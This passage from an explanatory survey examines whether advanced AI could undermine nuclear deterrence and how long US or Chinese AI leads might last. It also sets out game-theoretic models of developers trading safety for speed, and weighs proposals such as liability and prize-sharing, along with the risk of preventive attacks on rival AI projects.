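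Fearon's example of North Korea suggests that explosive growth alone would not give a country control over a nuclear-armed rival. The United States and South Korea together already have a 1,000-fold economic advantage over the North, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, but little ability to coerce it. But small arsenals would be the first to lose their value if AI improved both targeting and missile defense. If a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of a 50-warhead arsenal and the attacker had the same defenses, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that no warhead got through. A 40 per cent chance of losing at least one city is still a terrible risk, but a determined government might come closer to accepting it.

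Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Winter-Levy answers that the United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still lost. These wars show how hard it is to control a hostile country, but they would not reassure a government that fears for its own survival, because the Taliban lost power within about two months of the first American attack in 2001.

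### Whether countermeasures would arrive in time

States whose forces became vulnerable would try to protect them, and many of the methods are cheap and need no advanced AI. They could hide mobile launchers under netting, drive them faster or build decoys. Fearon notes that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in large lakes, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses. Lin points out that the defender can also test countermeasures on its own forces, while the attacker has to guess what those countermeasures are.

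Submarines are likely to stay hidden for a long time if technology develops at an ordinary pace. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies most often expected to expose them and found that only AI processing of passive sonar signals improved detection, and did so gradually. Sanchez thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Pimpale has more confidence in satellites that detect a submarine's wake by radar or find the submarine with lasers, which can reach depths of 200 meters in clear weather, but says only underwater drones could follow submarines consistently.

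Sanchez's study is good evidence about known technologies, but a forecast measured in decades may not hold if AI greatly speeds up research. At ten times the normal pace, twenty years of research would take two. Rendall and colleagues add that humans may be as poorly placed to judge whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power as gorillas are to work out how humans could defeat them. They also object to Fearon's doubts about defining superintelligence, because a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable. These arguments are a good reason not to be certain that deterrence will last, but they do not show that a disarming strike would work, which a leader would need to know before ordering one.

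Whether one state could gain a decisive advantage depends largely on whether its capabilities grow faster than its rivals can adapt. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy at times tracked Soviet submarines well, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. The United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal, but the Soviet delay shows that even a superpower can take years to correct a weakness. Pimpale argues that a country without advanced AI might pay more for each new missile silo than the leader would pay for the weapons to defeat it. In that case, adding silos would not protect the country for long.

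The leader would also need time to place sensors throughout the oceans or put thousands of interceptors in orbit, and rivals would see it doing so. A breakthrough in software could be harder to notice. Winter-Levy warns that if AI suddenly became much better at analyzing intelligence that a country already collects, the country's rivals might not know they had anything to respond to.

### How long a lead would last

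American AI developers are months ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, judged in April 2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI's results show the gap widening, but according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, independent measurements show it staying roughly constant. The gap can look very small when measured by performance. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Comparisons of released models also leave out models still in development.

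A seven-month lead would not be decisive by Aschenbrenner's own comparison with the Gulf War, where the decisive lead was 20 to 30 years. If technology advanced by a century in a decade, a seven-month lead would equal about six years of progress at the normal rate. For it to equal 20 to 30 years, technology would have to advance 34 to 51 times as fast as normal. Six years is still longer than the American nuclear monopoly lasted, but the United States could not use that monopoly to control the Soviet Union.

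AI could lengthen the lead if it speeds up the leader's research before rivals have anything similar. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The acceleration began around April 2024, roughly when developers introduced reasoning models and turned to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Better training methods may therefore explain much of it. AI developers' heavy use of AI coding agents is more direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

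Chinese developers seem to have kept pace through this acceleration, so faster progress does not necessarily lengthen the leader's advantage in months, although each month then represents a larger gap in capability.

Followers also benefit from the leader's work. Anyone can download open-weight models, and since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by only four months on average, according to Epoch AI. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI took 93 days to match one American model with its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on another index. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's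 work, which means training a model on another model's answers.

Theft could end a lead much faster. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that American companies' security was so weak that China could easily steal their key methods, or even a finished model that could automate AI research. China might then overtake the United States by being less careful, though it would still need enough chips to run the stolen model on a large scale.

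A country that leads in AI models may not lead in the manufacturing needed to turn new designs into weapons. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web, and Aschenbrenner notes that China added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. If the decisive weapons were needed in the millions, China might be able to build them faster even if American AI designed them first.

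### What leaders believe about the lead

The perceived advantage drives first-strike incentives, since leaders act on what they expect, as Mueller argues. The real advantage determines how an attack turns out, but it affects the decision to attack only to the extent that leaders can detect it.

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, which beat the best public American models in a test of front-end coding. Axios reported this under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) reported that K3 had scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models. CAISI noted that its estimate of K3's cyber ability was less certain than for other models because it came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. Within a week,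 a government could have read both that America had lost its lead in AI and that it was still far ahead in a skill with obvious military uses.

Doubt about whether a disarming strike would work restrains the leader more than it reassures the rival. Suppose both governments think the leader has a 60 per cent chance of disarming its rival. The 40 per cent chance of failure and retaliation gives the leader good reason not to try. But the rival thinks its deterrent would probably fail, and it can't be sure the leader will stay cautious, so it has a strong reason to build more weapons and to launch them on less evidence of an attack. That makes a false alarm more dangerous for both sides, as in Schelling's example of the warning system.

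The leader may also be too confident. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept an AI system's assurance that it had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. Rendall and colleagues worry that officials may rely too heavily on AI in a crisis, when they have little time and too much information. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more that, in a crisis, each side's fear of the other could lead one of them to strike first.

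Exaggerated claims about AI could make that fear worse. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) finds a lot of hype about military AI, especially among people in the industry. Weisiger thinks military AI will destabilize politics only if leaders believe such claims. Pimpale, who takes the technology much more seriously, expects governments to react before anyone finishes building it. They may expand their arsenals, shorten the time they allow for launch decisions and target their rivals' AI and chip industries. This could raise the risk of war even if Fearon is right that no AI system could disarm a nuclear power.

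## Deploying AI early to get ahead of a rival

A government or company can also go first without attacking anyone, by deploying its own AI system before it knows the system is safe. Safety testing and research on how to control a powerful system take time. A developer that skips some of this work may finish ahead of a more careful one, but a failure could harm both. Several researchers have formally modeled this choice, and they disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster would restrain the competitors.

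### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

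Suppose one team has a capability of 1.5 and takes every precaution, for a safety level of 1, while a weaker team has a capability of 1 and chooses a safety level of 0.4. Their scores, capability minus safety, are 0.5 and 0.6, so the weaker team wins, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety the teams would choose in equilibrium, depending on what they know about each other. When μ is 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

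| | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more enmity and more teams make the race more dangerous, as expected, but so does letting the teams know each other's capabilities. When two teams have this knowledge, the leader can see how much safety it can choose without losing the race. A leader that is far ahead can be careful, but at an enmity of 1, a leader that is only 0.1 ahead will choose a safety level of 0.1. Close races are common enough that this knowledge raises the average danger.

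In this model, the teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own, but knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if the teams know each other's capability and 78 per cent if each knows only its own. The model assumes that teams choose their safety levels once, cannot respond to what the others do, and cannot leave the race.

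### A catastrophe that deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared catastrophe may have no effect on the decision to deploy. In Tan's model, two states are close to having AGI and either can deploy it first. Let *s* be the chance that the system is safe, *V* the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each state, and *S* the share of the prize that goes to the state that comes second. The state that deploys first can expect

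(1 − *S*)*sV* − (1 − *s*)*D* − *I*,

and the other state can expect

*SsV* − (1 − *s*)*D*.

Both expressions contain (1 − *s*)*D*, because a catastrophe would hurt the state that waited just as much as the state that caused it. When a state compares leading with following, that term cancels. Leading is better once *V* is above a race threshold of

*I*/((1 − 2*S*)*s*).

A state with no rival would compare deployment with doing nothing, which is worth 0. For that state, deployment is worth the risk only if *V* is above

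(*I* + (1 − *s*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*s*).

Suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), the system has an even chance of being safe, deploying it reduces a state's payoff by 10, and a catastrophe reduces each state's payoff by 200. The race threshold is then 20, but deployment is worth the risk only if the prize is above 220. If the prize is 100, a state's expected payoff is 50 − 100 − 10 = −60 if it deploys first and −100 if it lets its rival deploy. Each state would therefore rather deploy than let its rival do so, even though both would be better off if neither deployed.

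Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". When *S* is 0, its width is (1 − *s*)*D*/*s*, which is 200 here. If *D* doubles to 400, the upper threshold rises to 420 and the race threshold stays at 20, so a worse catastrophe widens the range. If the follower's share is less than half, the range exists whenever (1 − *s*)*D* is greater than *SI*/(1 − 2*S*). Tan's printed version of this condition still contains *V*, which should cancel, and the paper's third proposition has the wrong sign for the difference between the thresholds, but neither error changes the argument.

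The temptation grows if a developer thinks its system is safer than its rival's. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium", which equals *D* times the difference between the two chances of safety. If a state puts its own chance at 50 per cent and its rival's at 48, the premium is 4 and the race threshold falls from 20 to 12, or to 4 if *D* is 400. The developer that most fears a catastrophe may therefore be in the greatest hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in how the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have justified their companies' work. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, but at least one must be wrong. A developer that thought its rival's system was two points safer would have a reason to wait, and its threshold would rise from 20 to 28.

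Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would serve as the "warning shot" some people expect and make developers more careful, unless it led governments to change the rewards and penalties. A disaster might convince both sides that *D* is larger, but *D* does not affect the race threshold, and a larger *D* could even speed up deployment through the saviour premium. A disaster might also convince them that their systems are less safe than they thought. If *s* fell from 50 to 25 per cent, the race threshold would double, but only to 40.

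Some experimental evidence fits Tan's prediction that the level of risk matters little. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing how long the race would last. Their unsafe choices depended on how the race was going, not on the level of risk or their own attitudes to risk. But the experimenters varied a private risk, so a shared catastrophe cancelling out cannot explain the result, and the players seem instead to have reacted to falling behind.

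### If the rival might wait

Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which the harm from war does discourage a first strike. With the same numbers, the threshold for a nuclear first strike would be 220 instead of 20. But the two cases differ partly because Tan assumes that the nuclear rival will stay at peace unless attacked, while the AI rival will deploy unless someone else deploys first.

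Suppose instead that if one state waits, its AI rival deploys only with probability *r*. Tan's paper does not include this case. With *S* = 0, waiting is worth −*r*(1 − *s*)*D*, and the race threshold becomes

(*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)*D*)/*s*.

With the earlier numbers, the threshold is 20 if the rival is certain to deploy, 40 if the chance is 90 per cent, 120 if it is 50 per cent, and 220 if the rival is certain to wait. The catastrophe cancels out completely only when *r* is 1, and the larger the catastrophe, the more a small doubt about whether the rival will deploy raises the threshold. If *D* were 2,000, the threshold at a 90 per cent chance would be 220 instead of 40.

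Waiting can also help if the rival is certain to deploy, but later and after more safety work. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time, but the follower in the model faces the same chance of catastrophe as the leader. If the rival's system would have a 70 per cent chance of being safe by the time it was ready, waiting would be worth −60, and the race threshold would then be 100.

The outcome now depends partly on what each state expects the other to do. If the prize is 100, deploying is worth −60 and waiting is worth −100*r*, so a state should deploy if it thinks *r*, the chance that its rival will deploy in its place, is above 60 per cent. As in the assurance game, two states can both wait if they trust each other but will both hurry if they don't. Tan's "suicide region" is therefore also the range in which trust could prevent early deployment.

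A state's behavior affects what its rival expects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a state that assumes its rival will deploy may help make that true. Tan answers that the race is already underway and that the rival will accelerate by default. This may be right, especially if neither state can see what the other plans to do, but the cancellation depends on this judgment about the present situation.

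### Models in which both sides can hold back

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* when AGI arrives.

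If one country keeps to the baseline pace, accelerating raises the other's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) before counting the danger. If that gain exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If it is less than *c*, the game is an assurance game, and both can keep to the baseline pace.

For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 24. Both countries accelerate if *c* is 10. If *c* is 40, the expected payoffs are:

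| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 60, 60 | −4, 44 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 44, −4 | 20, 20 |

If Country 2 keeps to the baseline pace, Country 1 does better to do the same, because it gets 60 rather than 44. If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 gains 24 by accelerating too, however large *c* is, because Country 2's choice has already created the danger and *c* cancels out. It also cancels out in Tan's model, where the state is always in the right-hand column.

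A larger *c* still helps, because the countries then need less trust in each other. When *c* is 40, a country should keep to the baseline pace if it is at least 60 per cent sure that the other will. When *c* is 240, it needs to be only 10 per cent sure.

In another version, the countries earn ordinary returns from AI in each round until AGI arrives. Suppose *c* is 10 and each country must stick to one pace throughout. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, both can keep to the baseline pace as long as it earns them about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, the baseline pace must earn them 14 more. When the danger is small, restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI becomes more likely to arrive soon. When *c* is 40, the effect reverses, because the harm from accelerating then outweighs the gain once AGI arrives.

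When the countries can change pace, each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. This threat can support restraint if AGI is probably far off and mutual restraint has higher returns than mutual acceleration. It is much weaker if AGI may arrive in the next round, and useless if the countries cannot detect each other's acceleration.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play. Root's first game is a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each can gain by sabotaging the other. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse,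 misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems to others. As in Abraham and colleagues' model, a large enough shared danger changes the result.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses removes that danger from its own system but is less likely to win. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*, which can be much greater than 1.

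For two equally capable states, pausing is the best reply to a pause if *C* is above

*W*(1 − exp(−*b*))/(2(1 − *s*)) − 1.

Here *s* is 0.85, the safety of a state that races, and *b* is (1 − *s*)/σ, where σ measures how uncertain the outcome of the race is. Pausing is the best reply even to a rival that races if *C* is above

*sW*(exp(*b*) − 1)/(2(1 − *s*)) − 1.

These formulas give the following thresholds:

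| | Both can pause if *C* is above | Both will pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Safe defeat worth 0.3, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the first threshold, both states race. Between the first and second thresholds, they are in an assurance game. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one of the states always wins, so σ works more like the amount of luck in the race. The larger σ is, the less a state gains by racing.

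Pausing can make sense even against a racing rival because the state that pauses may still win. In the first row of the table, it has an 18 per cent chance of winning with a safe system, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent. The harm from a catastrophe therefore still affects the choice between racing and pausing, whereas in the other two models it cancels out of that comparison when the rival races.

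A joint pause can be harder to achieve when one state is ahead. Suppose that, with σ at 0.1 and a winner-takes-all prize, the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader would pause, whatever its rival did, if *C* were above about 1.4. The weaker state would race unless *C* were at least about 3.6, because racing against a paused leader would raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. If *C* were 2, the leader would therefore pause while the weaker state raced.

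This model also makes a pause more attractive than a ban, because when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and each has an even chance of the prize. Under a ban, nobody builds it and both get 0, while a state that breaks the ban gets 1 with a probability of 85 per cent and otherwise loses *C*. Both can then hold back only if *C* is above 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, compared with 1.6 in the first row of the table. The threshold rises to nine times the value of the prize if the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and to 99 times if it is 1 per cent. Apart from the cost of deployment, this is the same comparison as Tan's upper threshold.

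Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, polls and new AI safety institutes to argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. This is good evidence of growing concern, but it does not show that any government thinks a catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good, let alone 5.7 times.

Much of the disagreement between these models is about what a state gains by holding back. In Tan's model, it gains no safety, because the rival will deploy anyway. In Abraham and colleagues' model, holding back avoids the danger only if the rival holds back too. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that holds back also has some chance of winning safely against a rival that races.

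The outcome also depends on how much of the danger comes from haste. Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI developed at the baseline pace carries none of the cost *c*. If the cost to each country were instead 30 at that pace and 40 with acceleration, only the extra 10 would count against accelerating. That is less than the gain of 24, so the countries would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. AGI could therefore be very dangerous at any pace without giving the countries enough reason to slow down.

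### What each side can see

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals' capabilities could make a race more dangerous. Tan partly agrees, expecting monitoring to reduce the pressure to rush early in a race but increase it near the end. If the leader learns that its rival is years away from AGI, it can take its time over safety. But a state that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

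Transparency can do more good when competitors can respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep advancing a technology until they decide to stop for good. Each advance raises a firm's profits but may cause a disaster that ends the profits of both. When the danger is high, a firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, neither goes past the point where the danger outweighs the gain from getting ahead. For instance, if another month of work would raise a firm's profits by 3 per cent, the firm stops when that month carries a 3 per cent chance of disaster. It knows its rival will see this and stop too.

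This result can fail if news of a stop takes too long to arrive. In some equilibria, both firms then race forever and disaster is certain. Faster monitoring can also cause trouble, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither may stop first. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Tan's assumption that the rival is sure to deploy is an extreme case of this distrust.

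In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let the firms change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. Suppose joint development at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 4 per cent a year, and safety research moves half as fast. Slowing to the pace of safety research would reduce profit growth by 2 percentage points a year, so both firms would be better off slowing down if the danger from racing were equivalent to a chance of disaster above about 2 per cent a year.

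That does not guarantee they will slow down. Fudenberg and Koh find that, of the two patterns, only racing can last when the danger is low and only pacing when it is high. At intermediate levels, either can last. Faster progress in safety research favors pacing but is never enough by itself to rule out racing. If firms can hide their newest systems until release, pacing is harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

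Armstrong and colleagues therefore warn mainly about knowing how capable a rival is when neither side can respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms benefit from seeing what a rival is doing early enough to respond.

### Penalties, shared prizes and common limits

In Tan's model, a single authority deciding for both states would count the loss from a catastrophe twice, once for each state. With the earlier numbers, it would deploy only if the prize were above 420. Tan proposes two ways to raise the race threshold from 20 to that level.

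One is liability, where a regulator could make a developer put up money before deployment and keep it if the system is unsafe. If the developer stands to lose *L*, the race threshold becomes (*I* + (1 − *s*)*L*)/*s* when the winner takes all. A liability of 200 would raise the threshold to 220, and one of 400, twice *D*, would raise it to 420. Tan acknowledges that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but smaller sums would still help, especially against disasters that people could survive.

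Tan would have the developer lose the money for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed, because nobody could collect it after an existential catastrophe. In Tan's formula, however, the developer loses the money only if the system is unsafe. A certain loss of 200 would have the same effect as 400 does in the formula.

Tan's other proposal is to share the prize, for instance through a "windfall clause" that commits the winner to distribute part of its profits. The race threshold reaches 420 when the follower's share is

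(1 − *s*)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − *s*)*D*),

which is 100/210, or about 48 per cent. Smaller shares do much less. A share of 25 per cent raises the threshold only to 40, and a share of 40 per cent raises it to 100. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds prize-sharing to Armstrong and colleagues' model, where it should work much like lower enmity, because losing matters less to a team that still gets part of the prize.

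Both proposals suit companies in one country better than rival states, because no regulator can collect a penalty from both the United States and China. Money is also poor compensation for a state that fears for its independence. The commitment problem remains too, since a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could stop paying.

Sharing the prize may still slow companies down more than liability would. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares two reasons labs race, which are that each wants the prize and that each bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan takes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing top human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. In Gan's model of three labs, a common limit on the share of computing power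 used for capability research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent.

If Gan removes the contest for the prize first, this closes more than 90 per cent of the gap between those two levels of risk. The contest's share depends on which cause Gan removes first, and it averages 65 per cent over both orders. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 per cent. These figures are illustrations, not measurements. Gan set the labs' sensitivity to the prize so that they would race at the assumed speed, which helps explain why the prize matters so much.

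In the same model, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common limit, because its rivals slow down only partly. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, though, labs release findings after a delay, and the releases also help foreign rivals. Requiring more safety research without limiting speed also does less than a common limit. Even if every lab had to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 54 per cent.

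## Whether a state would attack a rival's AI project

A state that expects to lose the race to AGI can also try to stop the winner. No government has yet attacked another country's AI project for this reason, so judging the risk depends on understanding what would make an attack look worthwhile. Burdette and Demelash (2025) of RAND developed a framework for assessing this in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They take no position on whether AGI is coming, and ask what governments would be tempted to do if rapid progress continued.

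### What a government would weigh

A government has more reason to attack if it expects AGI to cause a large shift in power soon. In the simple model of preventive war, the declining state fights only when its chance of winning is about to fall sharply. If AGI spreads through economies over decades, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, rivals can adopt it too and stay roughly level. If a large shift is still ten years away, a government has time to catch up, spy or negotiate, and it may find that the forecast was wrong.

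The attack must also work and have lasting effects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even if an attack destroyed a country's computers, the country would still have its researchers, their methods and probably copies of its models.

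Delaying a rival's AI project helps a state most when it is close behind. If state B trails state A by seven months, an attack that sets A back a year puts B five months ahead, though A then has the same motive to attack B. If B trails by five years, a year's delay changes little unless B is prepared to attack repeatedly. A potential target can also make its project harder to set back. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States deter conflict by making its AI industry more resilient, much as the superpowers made their nuclear forces safer from attack during the Cold War.

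An attack would have very serious consequences. Amazon, Google and Meta invested about $257 billion between them in 2025, according to figures in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, so an attack on American AI would be an attack on some of the country's largest companies. An attack by the United States or China on the other's AI project could also lead to nuclear war.

Finally, an attack has to be better than the alternatives, which include racing harder, stealing the rival's work and reaching an agreement. As an invented example, suppose B loses 100 if A gains a decisive advantage, and *p* is the chance that A will gain one if B does nothing. If B races, it loses 5 and halves that chance. If B attacks, it loses 40, counting the risk of retaliation, and eliminates the chance.

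Racing is then better than doing nothing if *p* is above 10 per cent, but attacking is better than racing only if *p* is above 70 per cent. If the attack removes only 60 per cent of the danger, racing is always better than attacking. But if B is so far behind that racing removes only 20 per cent of the danger, a completely successful attack is B's best choice if *p* is above about 44 per cent.

Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. In their framework, the pressure to attack is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will soon cause a very large shift in power, that an attack would stop it or delay it for a long time with tolerable consequences, and that no alternative would work as well. Few leaders are likely to hold all three beliefs at once.

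They also conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This makes sense, because a state that already has AGI knows what it can do and may be able to use it in the attack. A state without AGI would risk war over a technology that might be less capable than its rival hopes. The United States did not attack to keep its nuclear monopoly, though at first it had too few bombs to be confident of winning.

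Uncertainty could either encourage or discourage an attack, according to a summary of the work in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*. Leaders who don't know what AGI will do may fear the worst, but may also hesitate to take a great risk when they can't tell how large or close the danger is. In the nuclear era, uncertainty about the targets helped restrain the United States in 1964, but uncertainty about Iraq's program did not stop Israel in 1981.

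Because so much depends on what leaders believe, warning them about AGI could itself be dangerous. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discusses this dilemma in *Import AI 430* (2025), in connection with RAND's revised paper *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. He notes that most people would say policymakers should know what is coming, but that a government convinced of AGI's power has more reason to attack. Keeping governments uninformed is also risky, because they could discover the danger late and have little time to consider anything except force.

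### If superintelligence is worth racing for

The strongest warnings come from people who take the claims about superintelligence at face value. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) adopt, without defending, two assumptions they find in arguments that the United States should race to build superintelligence. The first is that whichever state builds it first will gain a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They point out that a Chinese government reasoning the same way would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might risk war to stop it.

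They think a state could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the importance of superintelligence, if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could win. But the case for racing assumes that governments understand what is at stake, and a project that needs huge data centers and chip supplies is unlikely to stay secret. Rivals might hold off from attacking if the race were close, but then the state that started it could not count on winning.

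China would have to consider American nuclear retaliation, but Katzke and Futerman argue that its leaders might expect a limited attack to lead only to a limited war, because the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. They suggest that the option of a non-nuclear attack could make war more likely, because such an attack would seem less likely to provoke full retaliation. They call this kind of attack preemptive, but it would be preventive by the usual definition.

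The commitment problem makes a peaceful settlement harder. A country that breaks a treaty usually loses something, such as trade or military cooperation, but a country with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore such penalties. China might gladly let the United States build superintelligence if it were sure of keeping its independence and sharing in the wealth, since that would be much better than risking a nuclear war. But China has no way to enforce an American promise of those terms after the shift in power.

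Private information adds to the difficulty. Satellites can show roughly how much computing capacity a data center has, but not which algorithms it runs or how good the resulting models are. Two governments may therefore disagree about how close the leading state is to superintelligence, and so about what it should have to concede. This problem will grow if developers keep their best models to themselves for longer.

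Rapid progress would leave governments less time to solve these problems. In the model of preventive war, the rising state, A, could compensate B for a slow decline but not for a sudden one. If Miles Brundage's forecast for 2027 is right, there would be very little time to set up new inspections or treaties. In the collection by Sarah Kreps and colleagues, Brundage warns against unbridled competition. Kreps argues there that developing AGI faster could improve stability, because she worries most about a long period of uncertainty. Faster development would help only if governments could tell when the uncertainty was over.

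Katzke and Futerman's argument also has a gap, because racing requires much less confidence than attacking. In the example above, racing was worthwhile at a 10 per cent chance of a decisive advantage, and attacking only at 70 per cent. If American and Chinese officials both put the chance at 20 per cent, the Americans could reasonably support a race while the Chinese reasonably opposed an attack. Katzke and Futerman's warning applies best to governments that are nearly certain of what superintelligence will do, or that have little hope of catching up.

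American rhetoric may push Chinese officials toward that certainty. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after ChatGPT's release, many people in US policy circles came to believe that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever built it first lasting dominance. Katzke and Futerman quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Rendall and colleagues quote a post in which President Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

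### Why China might prefer to follow

Chinese leaders may not see AGI this way. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that China might plan to copy American AGI. If so, it has little reason to attack, and its nuclear weapons would give it some protection while it caught up.

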